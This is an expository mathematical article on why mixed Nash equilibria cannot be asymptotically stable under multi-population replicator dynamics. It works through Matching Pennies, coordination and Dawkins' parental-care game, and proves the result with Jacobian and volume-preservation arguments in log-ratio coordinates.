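# Why mixed Nash equilibria are not asymptotically stable under replicator dynamics

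## Games, replicator equations and the meaning of stability

Game theory studies situations in which several players each choose an action and receive a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has such an equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. In many games, every equilibrium requires at least one player to randomise in exactly the right proportions.

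Nash's proof establishes that an equilibrium exists but not how players would reach it. Evolutionary game theory offers one kind of answer. It replaces the deliberating player with a large population whose members each use a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. The idea predates the field, and *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) traces it to an unpublished section of Nash's thesis, which sketched a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium. The best-known model of this kind is the replicator equation. In any finite game, the standard version with a separate population for each player role does not settle on a mixed equilibrium, in a sense defined below.

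### Finite games and their equilibria

A finite game has players numbered 1 to n, and each player i has a finite list of pure strategies. Every combination of pure strategies, one per player, fixes a payoff for each player. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and a mixed-strategy profile x contains one such distribution for each player. Write $x_{ih}$ for the probability that player i gives to pure strategy h, $u_i(x)$ for player i's expected payoff at x, and $u_i(h, x_{-i})$ for the payoff from playing h while everybody else follows x. Players randomise independently, so

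$$u_i(x) = \sum_h x_{ih}\, u_i(h, x_{-i}).$$

A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of its pure strategies' payoffs, which cannot exceed the highest of them. A profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy in use earns the highest payoff available to its player. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) calls this the best response condition. A player who randomises in equilibrium must be indifferent between the strategies in the mix, so nothing in that player's own payoffs favours the equilibrium proportions over any others. In a two-player game, the need to keep the opponent indifferent determines those proportions.

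Matching Pennies is the smallest example of a game with no equilibrium in pure strategies. Two children each show one side of a coin. The first wins a point from the second if the sides match and loses a point to the second if they differ. At every pure combination, one child would gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, each child shows heads with probability one half.

Games with no pure equilibrium are common. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) reports that if payoffs are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players or strategies grows. The chance of having none therefore approaches 1/e, or about 37%. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the chance of a pure equilibrium goes to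 zero as the number of strategies grows (*Distribution-Valued Games*, 2021).

A Nash equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others' strategies, so a player who deviates alone earns less. Strict equilibria are always pure, since a player who mixes has at least two strategies tied for best. A weaker condition, introduced by the economist John Harsanyi, is quasi-strictness, which requires every strategy a player uses to earn strictly more than every strategy that player leaves unused. The equilibrium of Matching Pennies is trivially quasi-strict because both players use all their strategies.

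Every two-player game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, but some three-player games have none. In *On the Hardness and Existence of Quasi-Strict Equilibria*, Brandt and Fischer give an example in which Alice, Bob and Charlie decide by a show of hands who takes out the garbage. Alice loses if exactly one hand goes up, Bob if exactly two do, and Charlie if all or none do. In the only equilibrium, Alice raises her hand, Bob does not, and Charlie tosses a coin. Alice and Bob would each lose just as often if they alone switched, so the equilibrium is not quasi-strict.

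Ties like these are what the term "non-degenerate" excludes. Usage varies, and *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) notes that no definition of degeneracy has general acceptance. For two players, von Stengel calls a game non-degenerate if no mixed strategy that uses k pure strategies has more than k pure best replies. Taking k = 1, each pure strategy has a single best reply, and so every pure equilibrium is strict. More generally, at an equilibrium (x, y),

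$$|\text{used in } x| \le |\text{best replies to } y| \le |\text{used in } y| \le |\text{best replies to } x| \le |\text{used in } x|.$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its numbers are equal. Both players therefore use the same number of pure strategies, and every pure best reply is played with positive probability, so every equilibrium is quasi-strict.

One of von Stengel's examples shows the usual mixture of types. Player 1 chooses among three rows and player 2 between two columns, with payoffs

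$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 2 & 5 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row against the first column is a strict equilibrium. The game has two other equilibria, both mixed. In one, player 1 plays (2/3, 1/3, 0) and player 2 plays (2/3, 1/3). In the other, player 1 plays (0, 3/5, 2/5) and player 2 plays (1/3, 2/3).

A degenerate game can instead have a continuum of equilibria. In the Entry Deterrence Game, which Weibull (1995) discusses in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a firm decides whether to enter a monopolist's market, and the monopolist either fights an entrant or yields. If the firm stays out, the monopolist's plan is never carried out, so it doesn't affect payoffs. Every profile in which the firm stays out and the monopolist would fight with probability at least one half is therefore an equilibrium.

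### The strategy space and its faces

A player's mixed strategies form a simplex with one corner for each pure strategy. This simplex is a line segment for a player with two pure strategies and a triangle for a player with three. The strategy space, the set of all mixed-strategy profiles, is the product of the players' simplices.

When two players have two strategies each, the set of mixed strategy profiles is a square. The horizontal axis shows the probability that player 1 uses their first strategy, and the vertical axis shows the probability that player 2 uses theirs. The four corners are the pure profiles. Along each edge, one player uses a pure strategy while the other mixes, and inside the square both players mix. The equilibrium of Matching Pennies is at the centre.

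A face of the strategy space consists of the profiles that use only a chosen nonempty subset of each player's pure strategies. The square has nine faces: itself, four edges and four corners. The relative interior of a face contains the profiles that give positive probability to every chosen strategy. The relative interior of an edge is the edge without its endpoints. A corner, or vertex, is a single point and is its own relative interior. Every profile belongs to the relative interior of exactly one face, the one defined by the strategies the profile uses. The strategy space of the 3×2 game above is a triangular prism, and each of the game's two mixed equilibria lies inside a rectangular side of the prism.

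### The replicator equations

Now let each player role have its own large population, strictly an infinite one. Each individual uses one pure strategy, and random matching repeatedly draws one individual from every population to play the game. The same x that described probabilities now describes shares: $x_{ih}$ is the fraction of population i that uses strategy h. The multi-population replicator equation, which the mathematician Peter Taylor proposed in 1979, is

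$$\frac{dx_{ih}}{dt} = x_{ih}\,\bigl[u_i(h, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\bigr].$$

A strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff in its own population. Suppose that in Matching Pennies 60% of the second population shows heads, while the first population is evenly split. In the first population, heads earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, tails earns −0.2, and the average is zero. The share of heads therefore grows at a rate of 20%, which from one half is an increase of 0.1 per unit of time.

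Biologists read payoffs as numbers of offspring and the replicator equation as natural selection. Sandholm (2007) points out in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that the same equation also describes imitation. In one of Weibull's derivations, people occasionally become dissatisfied and copy the first person they meet from their own population. If the rate of dissatisfaction falls linearly with payoff, with the same slope for everybody, the strategies' shares of the population follow the replicator equation up to a change in the unit of time. Some rules for individual learning also lead to the equation.

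There is also an older, single-population version, which Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. It applies to symmetric games, in which both players have the same strategies and the same payoffs, and it matches members of one population with each other. If A is the payoff matrix and $x_h$ the share of strategy h, then

$$\frac{dx_h}{dt} = x_h\,\bigl[(Ax)_h - x \cdot Ax\bigr].$$

The two equations look almost identical, but in the single-population equation a strategy also meets copies of itself, so its payoff can depend on its own share. In the multi-population equation, the payoff $u_i(h, x_{-i})$ does not depend on any shares in population i. The instability result holds only for the multi-population equation, and some mixed equilibria are stable in a single population.

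Three facts follow almost directly from the form of the equations.

- Faces are invariant: a path that starts in a face never leaves it. A strategy with share zero has growth zero, so nothing brings back an absent strategy. Nor can a strategy in use die out in finite time, because the path would then have to run into another path that lies wholly in a smaller face, and distinct solutions of the equation never meet. A share can still shrink towards zero in the limit.
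- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, a state where all change stops. All strategies in use earn the same, hence they all earn the average, and every bracket that matters is zero.
- Every rest point in the interior of the strategy space is a Nash equilibrium. All strategies are in use there and all earn the same, so no better one is available.

The third fact fails on the boundary. Every pure profile is a rest point, whether or not it is an equilibrium, because each population has only one strategy left. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating, two populations of pure cooperators would stay as they are forever, but even a tiny share of defectors in either population would grow and displace the cooperators there. Being a rest point is therefore weak evidence that the process will end up there, and how the process behaves near the point matters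 more.

### Three notions of stability

A rest point is Lyapunov stable if paths that start close enough to it stay close. Formally, for every neighbourhood U of the point there is a smaller neighbourhood V such that paths starting in V never leave U. A rest point is attracting if all paths that start close enough converge to it. It is asymptotically stable if it is both Lyapunov stable and attracting.

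A marble at the bottom of a bowl is asymptotically stable. If nudged, it rolls about until friction brings it to rest at the bottom again. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. After a small push, it swings through a small arc forever.

An attracting point need not be Lyapunov stable. Weibull gives a counterexample in which a flow in the plane draws every state except the origin towards a circle and carries it counterclockwise around that circle, slowing to a halt at one point. Every path except the one resting at the origin converges to that point. However, a state that starts just past the point on the circle has to travel all the way round before it returns, so it moves far from the point no matter how close it started.

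The definitions carry over to closed sets of states, with distance to the set replacing distance to the point. A neighbourhood of the set is an open region containing the whole set. A path may converge to a set without converging to any single state in it. If the flow in the last example never slowed to a halt, the circle would still be asymptotically stable as a set, even though states on it would keep going round forever. The extension is useful because a process that never settles at a mixed equilibrium could still settle into a narrow cycle around it.

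A Lyapunov stable equilibrium keeps nearby populations nearby, but theorists usually ask for asymptotic stability because nobody knows the dynamics exactly. Real populations have some mutation, experimentation and error, and slightly different habits of imitation give slightly different equations. An asymptotically stable equilibrium survives such changes if they are small enough, in that the altered dynamics still have an asymptotically stable point or set close to it. Lyapunov stability on its own can vanish under an arbitrarily small change. For a frictionless pendulum, slight air resistance makes it settle, while a slight push in the direction of each swing drives it away from rest. Weibull notes that arbitrarily small changes to the replicator equation can likewise make the equilibrium of Matching Pennies either asymptotically stable or unstable.

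This is a reason not to rely on Lyapunov stability, but it does not make asymptotic stability the right test for every purpose. Weibull concedes that in some games asymptotic stability seems stricter than a robust prediction requires. Still, asymptotic stability is the natural test of whether selection will bring a population back to an equilibrium after a disturbance.

### The theorem

Under multi-population replicator dynamics, no closed set in the relative interior of a face is asymptotically stable unless the face is a single pure profile. Weibull states a slightly more general form of this result, which builds on earlier work by Hofbauer and Sigmund.

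The theorem holds because the flow, after a suitable change of speed along its paths, preserves volume and so cannot shrink a neighbourhood onto a set in the relative interior of a face larger than a point. Every mixed equilibrium lies in the relative interior of such a face, so the theorem covers them all. It also rules out attracting cycles and more complicated attractors that stay away from the boundary of their face. Asymptotically stable sets can include boundary points. For example, the whole strategy space is asymptotically stable because no path leaves it.

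In the 3×2 game above, the theorem rules out asymptotic stability for two of the three equilibria, leaving only the strict one. Matching Pennies has a single equilibrium, and the theorem shows that it is not asymptotically stable. About 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium. These games still have mixed equilibria, but none that are asymptotically stable.

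## Two players with two strategies: cycles and saddle points

In a game with two players and two strategies each, let x and y be the shares of populations 1 and 2 that use their first strategies, so that each state is a point (x, y) in the square. The average payoff in population 1 is x times the first strategy's payoff plus 1 − x times the second's, so the first strategy beats the average by 1 − x times the gap between them. The same holds in population 2, and the replicator equation becomes

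$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,f(y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)\,g(x).$$

The function f(y) is the payoff advantage of the first strategy over the second in population 1, and g(x) is the corresponding advantage in population 2. Payoffs in each population depend only on the other population's shares, so f depends only on y and g only on x.

### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, let x and y be the shares that show heads. Heads earns y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 in the first population and tails earns 1 − 2y, so the advantage of heads is 4y − 2. The second child's payoffs are the negatives of the first's, which gives

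$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(4y-2), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\,y(1-y)(4x-2).$$

In the earlier example, the first population starts evenly split and 60% of the second shows heads, so x rises at first. Once x is above one half, tails has the higher payoff in the second population, and y falls. When y drops below one half, x starts to fall as well, and when x drops below one half, y starts to rise. The state therefore moves clockwise around the centre of the square, but the signs alone don't determine whether it spirals inwards or outwards, or returns to where it began.

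It returns to where it began, because the product V = x(1−x)y(1−y) never changes. The logarithm of V changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln V = (1-2x)(4y-2) - (1-2y)(4x-2) = 0.$$

V is 1/16 at the centre and zero on the edges. Its logarithm is strictly concave and peaks at the centre, so the states that share any value of V between 0 and 1/16 form a closed curve around the centre. Each path stays on its curve and, because the curve contains no rest point, goes round it forever. In the example, V is 0.06 along the path, and both shares swing between 40% and 60%.

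Asymptotic stability requires an equilibrium to be both Lyapunov stable and attracting, and this one is only Lyapunov stable. Every neighbourhood of the centre contains a smaller one, made up of the states whose V is close enough to 1/16, that no path leaves. But a path that starts away from the centre keeps its initial value of V, which is below 1/16, so it can't converge to the centre, where V equals 1/16.

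The standard local test gives a consistent but weaker answer. Close to a rest point, small deviations approximately follow a linear equation. The matrix of that equation, called the Jacobian, contains the partial derivatives of dx/dt and dy/dt. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, deviations die out, and if any has a positive real part, some deviations grow. For Matching Pennies, the Jacobian at the centre is

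$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are ±i. Purely imaginary eigenvalues mean that deviations in the linear equation rotate without growing or shrinking. In the full equation, the terms that the linear approximation drops could still produce a slow spiral in either direction. The constant V rules that out.

The eigenvalues also give the period of a small loop, 2π or about 6.3 units of time. Larger loops take longer, about 8 units if the shares swing between 10% and 90% and 12 if they swing between 1% and 99%. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré note in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) that the period grows without bound as the loops approach the boundary. Near a corner, almost everybody in each population uses the same strategy, so there is little variation for selection to act on.

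The populations' average over each loop equals the equilibrium, even though they never settle there. The quantity ln[x/(1−x)] changes at the rate 4y − 2 and returns to its starting value after each loop, so y averages one half over the loop. The same argument with ln[y/(1−y)] shows that x also averages one half. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), an evolutionary model of ethics in pharmaceutical medicine, uses this argument for cycles around an off-centre equilibrium.

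### A coordination game

Now let both players want to match. Each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. With x and y as the shares that use A, the advantage of A in the first population is 2y − (1 − y) = 3y − 1, and the equations are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(3y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(3x-1).$$

The game has two strict equilibria, everybody on A and everybody on B, and a mixed equilibrium at x = y = 1/3. At the mixed equilibrium the Jacobian is

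$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2/3 \\ 2/3 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 2/3 and −2/3. If both populations have slightly too many A-players, the excess grows at a rate of about 67% per unit of time. If one has slightly too many and the other too few by the same amount, the deviations shrink at that rate. A rest point that attracts in one direction and repels in another is a saddle. Since some deviations grow however small they are, this equilibrium is not even Lyapunov stable.

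Almost every path ends at one of the strict equilibria. When both shares are above one third, both keep rising, and when both are below, both keep falling. From the rest of the square, a path enters one of these two regions unless it lies on the single curve that leads into the saddle. This game also has a constant of motion, the ratio of x(1−x)² to y(1−y)². The ratio equals 1 at the mixed equilibrium, and the only states off the diagonal that share this value satisfy

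$$x + y + \sqrt{xy} = 1.$$

Populations that start above this curve end up on A, and those that start below it end up on B. The region above it covers about 74% of the square.

The equilibrium with the higher payoffs can attract fewer starting points. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse a Stag Hunt in which hunting stag earns 5 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 3. The mixed equilibrium has 60% stag hunters in both populations. More than half of all starting points lead to hare, even though everyone would earn more if all hunted stag.

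### The battle of the sexes

The cyclic case entered biology through a game about parental care in Richard Dawkins' *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Males are either faithful or philandering, and females are either coy or fast. A coy female insists on a long courtship, which a philanderer refuses. A fast female mates at once, and a philanderer then leaves her to raise the child alone. *Reducing courtship time promotes marital bliss* (Cressman and Křivan, 2020) gives Dawkins' numbers: a child is worth 15 to each parent, raising it costs 20 in total, and courtship costs each partner 3. The payoffs are as follows, with the male's first.

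| | Coy female | Fast female |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful male** | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| **Philandering male** | 0, 0 | 15, −5 |

Fast females do better than coy ones among faithful males because they skip courtship. Once females are fast, philandering males do better than faithful ones. Among philanderers, coy females do better because they avoid being left with the child, and once females are coy, only faithful males get to mate. In the only equilibrium, 5/8 of the males are faithful and 5/6 of the females are coy.

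Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund gave the game its replicator equations in 1981. With x as the share of faithful males and y as the share of coy females, the advantage of being faithful is 12y − 10 and the advantage of being coy is 5 − 8x. The product x⁵(1−x)³y¹⁰(1−y)² never changes, so the populations go round closed curves just as in Matching Pennies. (Economists use the name "battle of the sexes" for a different game, in which a couple wants to coordinate on an evening out. Its mixed equilibrium is a saddle.)

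Cressman and Křivan point out that, with Dawkins' costs, the game has a mixed equilibrium surrounded by closed curves only if a child is worth between 13 and 20. Below 13, all males end up philandering and all females end up coy, so nobody mates. Above 20, all males still end up philandering, but all females end up fast, because even raising a child alone is worth the cost.

A more basic objection is that the replicator equation assumes that individuals inherit strategies asexually. Maynard Smith and Hofbauer therefore built a model with sexual inheritance and separate generations in *The "Battle of the Sexes"* (1986). One gene governs male behaviour and another female behaviour, and the payoffs are a more symmetric version of Dawkins'. The mixed equilibrium is unstable. When selection is weak, populations near the equilibrium move away from it, those near the boundary move inwards, and both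 approach the same cycle. As selection weakens towards zero, this cycle approaches one of the replicator equation's closed curves, on which the frequency of each behaviour swings between roughly 16% and 84%.

Dawkins' game thus still cycles in the genetic model, but the population no longer returns exactly to its starting point. The replicator equation has a continuous family of cycles, and nothing in it draws a population to a particular one. In the genetic model, small additional effects accumulate over many loops and move the population toward a single cycle.

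### The general case

Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, writes the replicator equation for any game with two players and two strategies each as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,\bigl[a-(a+b)y\bigr], \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)\,\bigl[-c+(c+d)x\bigr].$$

The four numbers are payoff differences. For example, a is the advantage of population 1's first strategy when everybody in population 2 uses their second strategy, and −b is its advantage when everybody there uses their first. Matching Pennies has a = b = c = d = −2, and the coordination game above has a = −1, b = −2, c = 1 and d = 2. The constant of motion is

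$$H = c\ln x + d\ln(1-x) + a\ln y + b\ln(1-y).$$

We can check this by differentiating H along a path. The x terms contribute [c − (c+d)x][a − (a+b)y], and the y terms contribute the same product with a minus sign, so they cancel.

An isolated equilibrium exists inside the square when a and b have the same sign and c and d have the same sign. It lies at x = c/(c+d) and y = a/(a+b). If all four numbers have the same sign, H has a single peak or trough there, and the equilibrium is called a centre because closed curves surround it. If a and b have the opposite sign to c and d, the equilibrium is a saddle.

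Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the same distinction in terms of incentives. The equilibrium is a centre when one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, and a saddle when both want to match or both want to differ. In Hawk–Dove, each side does best by being aggressive against a yielding opponent. Both players therefore want to differ, and the equilibrium is a saddle when two separate populations play the game.

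A system with a constant of motion H can have strict equilibria that attract all nearby paths, because H has no single limit at the corners where those equilibria lie. If H were continuous at such a corner, all the paths converging to it would need to share the corner's value of H. Near the corner of the coordination game where everybody uses A, H depends on the ratio between the two populations' remaining shares of B-players. Both shares shrink towards zero at the same percentage rate, so the ratio barely changes, and paths with different values of H can all converge to the corner.

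### Why the equilibrium cannot be a sink

The Jacobian explains why no choice of payoffs gives an attracting equilibrium inside the square. For the equations in terms of f and g it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} (1-2x)\,f(y) & x(1-x)\,f'(y) \\ y(1-y)\,g'(x) & (1-2y)\,g(x) \end{pmatrix}.$$

At an interior equilibrium both players are indifferent, so f(y) and g(x) are zero and both diagonal entries vanish. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are therefore λ and −λ, with

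$$\lambda^2 = x(1-x)\,y(1-y)\,f'(y)\,g'(x) = -\frac{abcd}{(a+b)(c+d)}.$$

A sink, a rest point whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts, would need a negative trace. If λ² is positive, the equilibrium is a saddle. If λ² is negative, the eigenvalues are imaginary, and the constant of motion shows that the equilibrium is a true centre. If λ² is zero, one player is indifferent whatever the other does. That player's population never changes, so the equilibrium cannot attract nearby states. Weibull uses a volume argument to reach the same conclusion for all these games.

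The diagonal entries are zero because a population's own shares do not affect the payoff difference between its strategies. If heads becomes too common in one population of Matching Pennies, nothing within that population pushes it back. The correction must come through the other population, which takes time to respond, and by then the first has overshot. Changing the payoffs can move the equilibrium or alter the speed of the cycles, but it cannot make a population correct itself.

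Song, Duong and Han (2026), in *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, draw payoffs at random for two populations with two strategies each. If individuals meet only members of the other population, a quarter of the games have an equilibrium inside the square, and it is always a centre or a saddle. If individuals meet only members of their own population, a quarter of the games again have an interior equilibrium, but a quarter of those are asymptotically stable. With both kinds of meeting, about 22% of games have an interior equilibrium, and a quarter of those are also asymptotically stable. In the last two cases, a population's own shares affect its payoffs, so the diagonal entries of the Jacobian are generally not zero.

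Part of the argument carries over to two-player games with more strategies. Hofbauer shows that the Jacobian at an interior equilibrium then has blocks of zeros where the two-strategy case has single zeros, and that for every eigenvalue λ, −λ is still an eigenvalue. The equilibrium therefore cannot be a sink. However, all the eigenvalues may be imaginary, and then linearization cannot determine whether the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Hofbauer gives a constant of motion only for special classes, such as rescaled zero-sum games, so the proof for the remaining games has to use volume.

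## Why the replicator flow preserves volume

A drop of dye in moving water drifts and stretches, sometimes into a thin filament. Because water hardly compresses, the dyed region keeps its volume and can't shrink to a point. A differential equation also defines a flow, with states in place of water particles. If that flow also preserves volume, an equilibrium can't attract all the states around it.

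The multi-population replicator equation preserves volume when we measure volume in the right way. Hofbauer credits this discovery to Ethan Akin, who recorded it in a remark on the last page of Eshel and Akin's *Coevolutionary Instability of Mixed Nash Solutions* (1983). There are two short proofs, one that changes the coordinates and one that changes the speed of the flow.

### Divergence and Liouville's formula

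Write a system of k differential equations as dx/dt = φ(x), where φ(x) is the velocity at state x. The divergence of φ is the trace of its Jacobian:

$$\operatorname{div}\varphi = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\partial \varphi_j}{\partial x_j}.$$

The divergence is the percentage rate at which a tiny box of states grows in volume as it moves with the flow. If the box's edges lie along the coordinate axes, the two ends of the edge in direction j move in that direction at slightly different speeds, so the edge lengthens at the percentage rate $\partial\varphi_j/\partial x_j$, or shortens if that number is negative. The box's volume is the product of its edge lengths, so it grows at the sum of these rates. The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian tilt the box, which doesn't change its volume to first order.

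Adding up the boxes gives Liouville's formula. If A is a region of starting states and A(t) is the region they occupy at time t, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\operatorname{vol}[A(t)] = \int_{A(t)} \operatorname{div}\varphi(x)\,dx.$$

If the divergence is zero everywhere, every region keeps its volume. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (2019) notes that, conversely, a flow that preserves the volume of every open region must have zero divergence everywhere.

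The frictionless pendulum is an example. Its state consists of an angle θ and an angular velocity ω, and in suitable units

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \omega, \qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt} = -\sin\theta.$$

Neither equation's right-hand side contains the variable whose rate of change it gives, so the divergence is zero. Air resistance adds a term −kω to the second equation. The divergence becomes −k, and the area of every region of states shrinks at the relative rate k.

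An incompressible flow can still have unstable rest points. With dx/dt = x and dy/dt = −y, a drop around the origin stretches along x and thins along y, while its area stays the same. Zero divergence therefore rules out sinks but allows both centres and saddles, the two kinds of isolated interior equilibrium in games with two players and two strategies each.

For those games, the divergence of the replicator equation in its original form is

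$$(1-2x)\,f(y) + (1-2y)\,g(x).$$

In Matching Pennies, the two terms of the divergence cancel at every state, so the flow preserves ordinary area in the square. In the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, the divergence is −4 at the corner where everybody uses A, and 3 at the corner where the first population uses A and the second uses B. Ordinary area shrinks near the first corner and grows near the second, so a general proof needs a different measure of volume.

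### Log-ratio coordinates

Pick a reference strategy for each player, give it the number 0, and describe population i by the log-ratios

$$z_{ih} = \ln\frac{x_{ih}}{x_{i0}}, \qquad h = 1, \dots, m_i.$$

A log-ratio of zero means that a strategy is as common as the reference strategy. A player with $m_i + 1$ strategies has $m_i$ log-ratios, and they determine all the shares:

$$x_{i0} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}}, \qquad x_{ih} = \frac{e^{z_{ih}}}{1+\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}}.$$

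Every choice of real numbers for the log-ratios corresponds to exactly one state in the interior of the strategy space. The conversion is smooth in both directions, as Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2012) show in *Higher Order Game Dynamics*, so we can study the flow in either set of coordinates.

The logarithm of a share changes at the share's percentage growth rate. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dz_{ih}}{dt} &= \frac{1}{x_{ih}}\frac{dx_{ih}}{dt} - \frac{1}{x_{i0}}\frac{dx_{i0}}{dt} \\
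&= \bigl[u_i(h,x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\bigr] - \bigl[u_i(0,x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\bigr] \\
&= u_i(h,x_{-i}) - u_i(0,x_{-i}).
\end{aligned}$$

The average payoff $u_i(x)$ was the only term that depended on population i's own shares, and it has cancelled. What remains is the payoff difference between two pure strategies, which depends only on the other populations. In particular, the right-hand side doesn't contain $z_{ih}$, and so

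$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{ih}}\left(\frac{dz_{ih}}{dt}\right) = 0$$

for every player i and every strategy h. These derivatives are the diagonal entries of the Jacobian. Their sum, the divergence, is zero, and by Liouville's formula the flow preserves ordinary volume in log-ratio coordinates.

Hofbauer used these coordinates for two-player games. The calculation works for any number of players, but it generally fails for the single-population equation, where a strategy's payoff can depend on its own share of the population.

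In Matching Pennies, take tails as the reference strategy and let z = ln[x/(1−x)] and w = ln[y/(1−y)]. The advantage of heads in the first population is 4y − 2, and y = eʷ/(1+eʷ), so

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2\,\frac{e^{w}-1}{e^{w}+1}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -2\,\frac{e^{z}-1}{e^{z}+1}.$$

Each right-hand side contains only the other variable. The Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4y(1-y) \\ -4x(1-x) & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

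which has zeros on the diagonal at every state, not just at the equilibrium. At the centre of the square it equals the Jacobian found earlier from the shares.

A drop of states in this game changes shape but keeps its area. Outer loops take longer than inner ones, so the inner part of the drop pulls ahead, and after many loops the drop is a long, thin spiral band.

### Changing the speed instead

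The older proof keeps the shares as coordinates and changes how fast states move. Weibull gives it in an appendix and credits the approach to Ritzberger and Vogelsberger (1990), in *The Nash Field*. It is easiest to see with two players and two strategies each. Divide both equations by the product of all four shares, x(1−x)y(1−y):

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{f(y)}{y(1-y)}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{g(x)}{x(1-x)}.$$

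Again neither right-hand side contains its own variable, so the divergence is zero.

The division doesn't change the curves that states follow or the order in which they pass through the points on them. It multiplies every component of the velocity by the same positive number, which changes the speed but not the direction. In Matching Pennies, the product of the shares is constant along each path, so states move around each loop faster by a fixed factor, about 17 on the loop where the product is 0.06.

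In other games, the factor varies along a path, but it stays between two positive bounds on any closed region inside the strategy space. Infinite time in one version therefore corresponds to infinite time in the other, so a path converges to a closed set in the interior under the new speeds exactly when it does under the old ones. This would not follow if each population had its own factor, because the direction of motion would change, and the stability of an equilibrium could change with it.

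For the general case, we first remove a redundant coordinate from each population. Each population's shares add up to one, so the strategy space has a lower dimension than the space that contains it, and its volume there is zero. Replacing $x_{i0}$ by $1 - \sum_{h\ge1} x_{ih}$ leaves coordinates in which regions of states have positive volume.

Write $r_{ih} = u_i(h,x_{-i}) - u_i(x)$ for the growth rate of strategy h, so that the original velocity is $\varphi_{ih} = x_{ih} r_{ih}$. Let P be the product of all shares in all populations, including the reference strategies. The new velocity is $\psi_{ih} = \varphi_{ih}/P$, and the quotient rule gives

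$$P\,\frac{\partial \psi_{ih}}{\partial x_{ih}} = \frac{\partial \varphi_{ih}}{\partial x_{ih}} - \varphi_{ih}\,\frac{\partial \ln P}{\partial x_{ih}}.$$

Raising $x_{ih}$ now lowers $x_{i0}$ by the same amount. The average payoff therefore changes at the rate $u_i(h,x_{-i}) - u_i(0,x_{-i})$, which equals $r_{ih} - r_{i0}$, while ln P changes at the rate $1/x_{ih} - 1/x_{i0}$. Substituting both,

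$$\begin{aligned}
P\,\frac{\partial \psi_{ih}}{\partial x_{ih}} &= \bigl[r_{ih} - x_{ih}(r_{ih}-r_{i0})\bigr] - \Bigl[r_{ih} - \frac{x_{ih}r_{ih}}{x_{i0}}\Bigr] \\
&= x_{ih}r_{i0} - x_{ih}r_{ih} + \frac{x_{ih}r_{ih}}{x_{i0}}.
\end{aligned}$$

A single strategy's term need not be zero, but the terms for one population add up to zero. The growth rates in a population, weighted by the shares, average to zero, so $\sum_{h\ge1} x_{ih}r_{ih} = -x_{i0}r_{i0}$. Since also $\sum_{h\ge1} x_{ih} = 1 - x_{i0}$, the sum over h is

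$$(1-x_{i0})\,r_{i0} + x_{i0}r_{i0} - r_{i0} = 0.$$

Each population contributes nothing to the divergence, so the whole divergence is zero.

The two proofs establish the same fact. When we convert shares into log-ratios, a small region's volume is multiplied by 1/P, the Jacobian determinant of the conversion. Volume in log-ratio coordinates is therefore ordinary volume weighted by 1/P, the same factor by which Weibull multiplies the speed. A flow with velocity φ preserves volume weighted by ρ exactly when ρφ has zero divergence. This is why the literature describes Akin's observation in two ways. Alishah and Duarte (2014) write in *Hamiltonian Evolutionary Games* that the flow preserves volume up to a change of time, whereas Hofbauer writes that it preserves a different volume from the ordinary one.

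### Infinite volume near the boundary

The weight 1/P rises without limit as any share approaches zero. With two players and two strategies each, it is 16 at the centre of the square and about 10,200 where each player's first strategy has a share of 1%. The weighted area of the whole square is infinite because, in log-ratio coordinates, its interior becomes an entire plane, with the edges and corners infinitely far away.

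Every neighbourhood of a corner also has infinite area in this measure, which is how a pure profile can attract all nearby states without violating incompressibility. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, and let x and y be the shares of cooperators. The equations for the log-ratios are simply

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -1, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -1.$$

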